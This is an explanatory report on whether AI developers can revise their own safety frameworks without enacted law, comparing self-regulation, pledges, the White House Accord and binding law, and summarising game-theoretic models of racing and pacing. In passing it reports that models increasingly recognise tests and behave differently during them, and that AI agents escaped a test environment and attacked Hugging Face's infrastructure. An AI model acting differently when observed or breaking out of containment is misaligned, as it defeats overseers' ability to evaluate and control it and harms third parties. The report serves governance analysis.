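# Whether AI developers can revise their own safety practices without enacted regulation

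## How AI safety practices are set and who can change them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. Each follows internal procedures for assessing whether a new model could cause serious harm and for reducing that risk. The companies mostly wrote these procedures themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. A company that wrote its own procedure can usually rewrite it. A change that no law required is a voluntary revision.

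### What the practices consist of

Developers first test a model for dangerous capabilities. They give it standard sets of questions and tasks (benchmarks) and ask specialists to attack it to find unexpected failures and ways it could be misused (red-teaming). They base release decisions partly on the results, so weaknesses in the tests matter. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

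A developer can use several safeguards against misuse. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, vet customers before giving them access to sensitive functions, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A thief who copied the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, could run the model without the filters. Developers therefore treat the security of model weights separately.

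Companies also decide whether to release a model, to whom and in what form. A company that offers a model through its own online service, or to a small group first, can still respond if something goes wrong, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety practices that start with closed-off test environments during research. Once a model is in use inside the company, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests its alignment, which is roughly whether it does what its developers intend. Protections against misuse follow when the public gets access. Much of this work happens before any customer sees the model, so it is hard for outsiders to observe.

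A safety framework is a published document that brings together a developer's practices for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying these levels first among the core components of any framework. Developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They then test whether a model has any of these abilities and use the results to help decide what to do next.

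*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve included provisions that let the company update its own framework.

### An example: a model near a biological-weapons threshold

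One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. To find out whether a model has reached this threshold, testers compare its answers to difficult biology questions with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps a novice.

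Test results can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include filters for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for prompts that get around the protections, and additional security controls.

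Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

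Companies have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the same test result could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They also note that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

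### Four ways a practice changes

An AI company can change a safety practice by its own decision, by agreement with competitors, to keep a promise to a government, or because a law requires it. These routes differ in who decides, who can check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Safety practices change fastest when the company can decide alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. Companies can also choose to be stricter than anyone requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence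 that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of development. In September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

Checks on such decisions are mostly internal. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If a report proves correct, the company commits to fixing the problem and to telling the board if there is a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. Beyond that, the sanction for a breach is damage to the company's reputation. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the outcome was safe. Williams and Freund object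 that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

A company that acts alone may also lose ground to a less careful rival, and an agreement between competitors would ease that concern. One option is pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it on September 12, 2026. Another is a common standards body. OpenAI said three days later that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the proposed name and says the model is FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers. Under such an arrangement, the firms decide jointly, the body they create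 checks compliance, and members face the penalties they have agreed to accept. The comparison with FINRA somewhat overstates the proposed body's authority, since federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA and a government agency supervises it.

Competitors who cooperate also run a legal risk that a company acting alone does not. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that pacing commitments raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, because they can look like a pact among rivals to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so a company might face legal trouble for keeping such an agreement. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for coordination on safety,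 while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies did not need one. The two positions may be closer than they look, because sharing test methods does not restrict output, while agreeing to train more slowly does.

A developer can commit to a conditional delay without an agreement with its competitors. In its own framework, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

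A pledge is a promise to a government or the public that carries no penalty of its own. Companies made pledges to the White House in July 2023, and sixteen developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Officials and companies may agree on the wording together, but each company decides how to carry out its pledge and often reports on the result itself. OpenAI described its own progress on the 2023 pledges in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) and on its summit pledges in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

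The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, provides for more checking. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on models, an internal team to ensure that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place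 by the end of January 2027. A company that misses those dates risks bad publicity and irritating the government. It may also make legislation more likely, since the Accord says that putting the steps into law may eventually make sense.

The effect of a pledge on a developer's practices is hard to isolate. OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems in November 2026 and said that the work "also" supported its commitments under the Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised to bring in outside evaluators in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

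Decisions by one company, agreements between competitors and pledges to governments all count as voluntary. The term covers a private memo that tightens a test unknown outside the company, a published framework that employees and journalists can later hold against the company, and a promise that a company makes because it expects a legislature to impose something more burdensome if it refuses. Some cases are hard to classify. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models, while the government kept its rulebook private. Because outsiders cannot read those rules, they can hardly judge how free a company is to decline them.

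An enacted rule is a duty that a legislature, or a regulator it has empowered, sets in a statute or binding regulation, with a penalty for breach. Public authorities can investigate, and a company that breaks the rule faces the penalty even if the public takes no interest. The law may still leave companies to write their own safety practices. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the law makes them publish, follow or defend them. A developer under such a law still chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, but it must follow the framework it publishes.

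As a result, companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties and their own safety practices. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also addresses its statutory duties in separate documents. Anyone who wants to know whether a company may drop a particular safeguard must therefore first check which document contains it and then whether a law requires it anyway.

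### Terms for the contest over rules

Whether a practice becomes an enacted rule depends partly on the companies that would have to follow it. The same rule may both harm and protect an established company's position. An audit requirement, for example, costs a large developer money but could put a small rival out of business. In its framework, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance burdens.

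Obstruction is action that stops, delays, weakens or redirects a proposed or enacted rule. The term covers quiet amendments as well as open campaigns, whether or not the rule was a good one. Preemption is federal law or action that displaces state law on the same subject. It matters particularly because two of the main US laws on frontier models, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are state laws.

### Timeline

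- **July 2023:** AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **January 2026:** California's SB 53 takes effect.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its framework.
- **July 2026:** AI agents escape a test environment at OpenAI and attack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
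- **September 2026:** President Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House Accord.
- **December 2026:** The administration and the signatories set dates for carrying out the Accord.

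## The arguments for leaving revision to developers and for enacting rules

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that safety practices must change as models improve, but they disagree about who should decide on the changes. Some would leave the decision to the companies, while others would have the state license private bodies to set standards. Some would let voluntary practices mature before legislators turn them into law, and others want binding law now.

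### Leaving the decisions to developers

President Trump told reporters "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" after the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, according to a report carried by KSL. His administration's reasons for relying on the companies are mostly growth and rivalry with China. Trump regards unrestrained development as the key to winning that rivalry, and he has tried to block state laws because, he argues, a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were enthusiastic, and some expected the hands-off approach to raise profits for companies that build AI for defence and security.

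These reasons would hold even if developers were bad at safety. An older and more general argument is that developers would write better safety rules than the state, because companies hold information that a regulator has to ask for and can change a procedure without waiting for a legislature. *Consumer, Industry, or Government Regulation?* (2022), which is not about AI, argues that involving an industry in its own regulation eases the knowledge problem only "marginally" but gives the people who write the rules stronger reasons to adapt quickly.

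Ball (2025), a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that laws on AI can quickly become outdated. Legislators have often tied duties to characteristics of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Developers then began to build "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Thresholds can also become too broad, since one that covers only the most advanced models today will soon cover those of much smaller firms. Developers also update a model's weights almost weekly, so it can be unclear what counts as "the model".

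This is good evidence against writing detailed technical rules into a statute. It has less force against a law like California's SB 53, which leaves the thresholds to the developer, though even such a law has to define which companies it covers. The argument from knowledge also shows only that developers could write the best safeguards. A developer that knows a test is weak may also know that a better one would delay a launch. The case for leaving developers alone therefore assumes that safety is profitable for the company that provides it, or that the company will bear the cost anyway. Ball does not rely on that assumption. He thinks any sound system must make developers bear at least some of the cost of the harm their products cause.

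### Private standards under a state licence

Ball also distrusts a central government regulator. Apart from the risk of regulatory capture by AI companies, he expects the professions and industries that AI threatens, such as law, healthcare and the media, to press the regulator for rules that protect their own business. He proposes the following arrangement instead:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private standards bodies. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from industry.
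2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer against them once a year.
3. A developer that meets the standards receives a certificate. With it comes protection from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws it because the developer broke the standards.
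5. The commission audits the private bodies periodically. It can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring breaches, and every developer under that body then loses its protection.

The collective penalty in the last step is meant to keep developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If two companies choose a regulator known to be lax and a model from one of them causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and the other company then loses its protection from lawsuits too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might well hesitate to use it if most leading developers shared one regulator, because revoking that regulator's licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

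The protection would cover only misuse by others. A developer would remain liable if its own model escaped a test environment and harmed third parties, so the proposal would probably not have shielded OpenAI from liability for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Legislators could also limit the protection to incidents below some size, such as $500 million of property damage, or replace it with a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut. Ball expects that some companies might then choose not to participate. His proposal works only if developers fear misuse lawsuits enough to accept an audit in exchange for protection.

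To justify the trade, he compares AI with the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks judges and juries would be equally poor at setting standards for the misuse of a technology as general as AI. But he adds that many industries with such protection from liability are among the most heavily regulated in the United States. The comparison therefore supports giving up liability only if the private bodies' standards do roughly what regulation does for telephones. That would be hard for organisations that have to recruit some of their experts from the companies they oversee. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

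### Voluntary practice first, law later

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, also starts with practices that companies choose, but he expects the state to take them over in time. He wrote from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, as several companies were publishing safety frameworks. He argues that regulators struggle to write good rules for harms that nobody has studied well. As a warning, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean-energy projects that environmentalists want. A voluntary trial can show whether a practice is workable before a law requires it.

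Wildeford describes a sequence in which individual companies adopt policies, governments and companies then agree on broader goals, and the methods that prove workable become best practice. Legislators can codify these practices if companies do not follow them widely, and add to them if they are insufficient. His model is aviation, where airlines adopted voluntary standards through industry associations before federal regulators built on them.

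A voluntary practice can gain legal force even before a legislature acts. In a negligence case, courts often look at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that most developers use can become part of the standard of reasonable care. A developer that drops it takes a legal risk even where no AI statute mentions it. (Ball's safe harbour would remove much of this pressure from certified companies, at least over misuse.)

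The sequence needs time and failures small enough to learn from, and Wildeford doubts that either will be available with AI. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a catastrophic AI failure might leave nobody able to legislate. Aviation also had decades to develop its standards. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would and accept a greater risk of bad rules. In the meantime, companies can drop their own commitments. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025.

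### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Wildeford says the implicit threat of government action is one of the things that hold companies to their promises. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite built a general theory around that threat. They advise regulators to mix persuasion and punishment in a tit-for-tat strategy, which means cooperating with a company that cooperates, punishing one that does not, and forgiving one that improves. The regulator's options form an enforcement pyramid, with mild measures at the bottom that are used often and severe ones at the top that are used rarely. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the measures at the top are, the less often the regulator will need them, because companies know what could follow.

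Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed enforced self-regulation as a middle course between leaving companies alone and dictating their rules. In his version, each company writes its own rules, and a public authority ratifies them and enforces them if the company fails to. He did not consider this a radical departure, and he discussed partial versions that already existed in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals.

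SB 53 leaves out public ratification and lets a developer loosen its framework on its own authority. A developer that needed public approval for its framework presumably could not do this.

Responsive regulation depends on a threat that companies believe and can interpret. At the federal level in late 2026, the threat is hard to interpret. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after the Accord, and the White House told Anthropic that reporting and remedying incidents was "not optional", as KSL reported. Companies may well fear the government, but without published rules they cannot easily tell what would provoke it. Tit-for-tat loses much of its effect when companies cannot connect the government's response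 to their own conduct.

A company would still be rash to assume that a weak threat will stay weak. Ayres and Braithwaite report that enforcement of the Clean Water Act fell under President Reagan to 27% of its 1977 peak by 1982. After a backlash, it was 30% above the 1977 level in 1984. They also recognise that a regulator that cooperates closely with companies may end up serving them, and they propose giving citizen groups a formal role in the process to prevent this.

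### Binding law now

The Center for AI Safety published *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* in May 2024, just after sixteen developers had made their pledges in Seoul. The Center accepted that safety frameworks are useful as one layer of defence, but argued that the profit motive can erode safety practices even at well-intentioned companies, and that companies can break their promises without serious repercussions. It wanted binding duties, including for chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, because developing advanced AI requires large amounts of scarce computing power.

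A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's article, who had experience of voluntary commitments in other industries, objected that breaking a promise has serious drawbacks for a company. The company looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own employees, and customers or shareholders may claim that it misled them. In a large organisation, the teams and routines built around the promise are also hard to dismantle. These drawbacks are real, but most of them arise only if somebody notices the breach. They are also likely to be smaller for a developer that openly publishes a weaker framework than for one that secretly ignores a strong one.

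Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned days later. Drawing on that experience, they wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that outside regulation is necessary, as Business Insider reported. The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI's internal checks were weak at the time, but weaker evidence that profit was the reason.

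David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there. He had helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He called the White House Accord "no substitute for hard law", but he also wrote in *The Atlantic* that "We need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He blames a culture in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wants companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wants new science that can ensure models make safe choices when unobserved, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable models.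 A law could make companies wait for that science but could not produce it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Another objection to self-regulation would apply even if developers kept all their promises. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, asked whether the companies are "the right ones to have the power" to make decisions with such broad consequences for society. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements against requirements from political theory. Developers' voluntary commitments failed four of the six requirements, including accountability and whether the people affected can contest a decision, while American regulation of medical devices that use AI failed none. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate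 the effect of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much growth a country should give up for safety. But much of it is about facts: whether safety is profitable for the firm, whether outsiders can observe compliance, whether one firm can act alone, whether law can keep up with the technology, and whether good rules can pass.

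Ball expects companies that sell automation to large, regulated customers to depend heavily on their reputations, so a safety certificate might matter more to them than an ordinary fine. *New Self-Governance*, an economic theory of private regulation, likewise treats profit and loss as the likely incentives. These incentives may be stronger for some risks than for others. A bank has good reason to pay extra for a model that keeps its data secure, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against a biological attack by another customer.

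Compliance is difficult to observe because safety is difficult to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, as Rost points out, but no test can prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to tell them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, cannot compel a developer to give it access. A law would help if it required access and disclosure, but an inspector who could not interpret the results would struggle to enforce either a law or a voluntary commitment.

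How careful a company can be on its own depends on its rivals. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but one that cuts corners can move faster and take market share from the rest. If that is right, a developer may weaken a safeguard it believes in. A company has more room to be careful if its customers reward caution or if it has a large lead. Anthropic makes its own promise of delay conditional on having such a lead.

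Robinson observes that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", which supports both sides. At that pace, waiting for voluntary practice to mature looks dangerous, but passing a statute looks slow. The US Food and Drug Administration has partly addressed this problem for medical devices by approving in advance a range of changes that a manufacturer may make to an AI device, and setting the conditions that trigger a new review. A similar rule could let AI developers revise their practices within agreed limits. But when Rost examined the scheme, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so the method was untested on anything much like a frontier model.

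Someone who agrees that the profit motive weakens developers' promises could still reasonably prefer voluntary practice to a statute if the one likely to pass would be badly funded or would displace stronger state laws. Ball cites the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has too little money and outdated computer systems even though its mission frequently wins support from both parties. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able experts, so government need not lack competence.

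## What mathematical models say about safety under competition

Researchers who have modeled the race as a game and solved it get more varied results than Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma between careful and careless companies, which suggests that voluntary restraint cannot last. In these models, competitors sometimes hold back without any law, sometimes hold back only if each expects the other to, and sometimes race even though disaster is certain in the end. The models use invented numbers, so they cannot show which case describes AI in 2026, but they do show what the outcome depends on.

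### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. The paper appeared twelve days after Amodei called for pacing.

In this model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed, or racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. A racing firm's capability grows faster than this threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g so that capability stays level with the threshold.

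A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time, where α is the rate at which its own capability raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Risk depends only on the more advanced firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate λ called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms do not consider anyone else's losses.

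Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. Their main result (Theorem 1) compares the hazard with two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

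(Where the hazard grows with the distance above safety, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.)

Each cutoff measures the growth in profit that a firm gives up by pacing. Profits grow at rate α−β when both firms race and at g(α−β) when both pace, a difference of (1−g)(α−β). If the hazard is smaller than this difference, both firms are better off when both race than when both pace. No promise or threat could then sustain permanent pacing, because either firm can secure the payoff from mutual racing whatever its rival does.

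The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. The rival's progress lowers the firm's payoff by β whether or not the firm slows down, so β does not affect the firm's choice. By slowing down, the firm gives up (1−g)α in growth but avoids the hazard. Above this cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down alone. A firm that is behind or level cannot reduce the risk this way, because the risk depends on the leader and its rival would still be racing.

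### A worked example

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, values from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). Let the hazard jump to a constant λ as soon as capability passes the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × (2−1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

Two firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, each earns 1/(r − g(α−β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 times its initial rate of profit. If both race forever, each earns 1/(r − (α−β) + λ) = 1/(2+λ) times that rate. The table compares these results for three values of the hazard λ, then repeats the comparison with safety advancing at nine tenths of full speed.

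| Hazard λ | Both race | Both pace, g = 0.5 | Equilibrium, g = 0.5 | Both pace, g = 0.9 | Equilibrium, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing | 0.476 | Pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either | 0.476 | Pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing | 0.476 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3 and g = 0.5, the firms race even though racing makes an eventual disaster certain, because they discount the distant future and count only their own profits. Neither firm wants an agreement, so one would not help. If society would rather avoid the disaster, something has to change what the firms gain or lose, such as an enacted rule with a penalty.

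At 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. A public promise could help even without a penalty, since it may persuade each firm that the other will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can then sustain pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once either stops.

With g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and all three hazards lie above them. Pacing now sacrifices little growth because safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In this model, faster safety research reduces the danger at a given speed and can also turn a race that no voluntary agreement could stop into one that stops by itself.

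That result depends partly on the assumption that risk jumps as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If risk rises gradually from zero, faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where racing is less dangerous. In one such case, with g = 0.9, the effective hazard is 0.2018, barely above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises this way, the racing equilibrium persists even if safety progress is very close to full speed.

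Pacing also has to begin early. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, g is 0.5, and two level firms are already above the threshold. Under the pacing strategy, they pause until safety catches up only if they are no more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. A racing firm covers that distance in 0.06 units of time. If they are further above it, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and prolong their exposure to risk.

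### Why slowing down alone may gain nothing

In the middle case, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that starts level with the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival could pace until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival then joins it in pacing, the leader earns about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead and earns 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. In that case, the short period of safety is worth less to the leader than the lead it gave up.

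The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Anthropic has given a similar collective-action argument for making some of its own commitments depend on competitors. At a hazard of 1.2, however, the same slowdown against the same racing rival would benefit the leader (0.322 against 0.313). A company that says it cannot slow down alone is therefore making a claim about the size of the risk as well as about its competitors.

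Some executives have described preferences that fit the middle case. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Amodei said "I would prefer that." These answers did not commit either company to anything, so a firm that intended to race could give them too.

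### Hidden progress and distrust

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. But real developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model earns no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can now race for a time L before its rival notices. By then the firm has a lead of (1−g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races in response. Proposition 4 shows that below the lower cutoff, pacing still fails at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag.

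With g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, pacing yields a payoff of 0.400. A firm that abandons pacing gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately, 0.382 if the rival notices after a lag of 0.3, and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Abandoning pacing therefore yields more once the lag exceeds about 0.61, the time in which a racing firm gains 0.61 units of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the lower cutoff, this threshold falls to about 0.09. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

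Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research from within. Access alone would not be enough, because restraint in the model depends on when the rival learns of that progress, and an evaluator who reports only to the company or its board does not help the rival learn sooner. This matters for the arrangements of late 2026, in which companies admit auditors without promising to publish the auditors' findings.

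Visibility can also discourage firms from stopping early. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection makes stopping safer, because the rival soon sees it and can follow. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first, and over some range this incentive to wait eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop early. The result depends on stopping being irreversible, but companies don't usually describe a pause that way.

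### More than two developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that speeds up therefore gains the full competitive advantage but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

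In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab cut its research that far, its two rivals would reduce their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One lab's restraint would achieve about 27% of what the common rule achieves.

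These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the intensity of the race so that labs choose a 50% research share. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the Accord's audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, while labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4.1%. The audits could therefore be well worth having even though most of the risk would remain.

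Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which restraint sustains itself. The results differ mainly because labs in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time. This difference matters more than the number of firms. Real companies can also change speed, but they can respond only to what they see, so how long they take to detect a rival's change is the more important question for policy.

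Having more labs seems to make restraint harder. In Gan's main calculation, the research share rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four. Part of the increase comes from the assumption that each lab's share of the total danger shrinks as labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, its research share can fall, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

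### Pledges with and without sanctions

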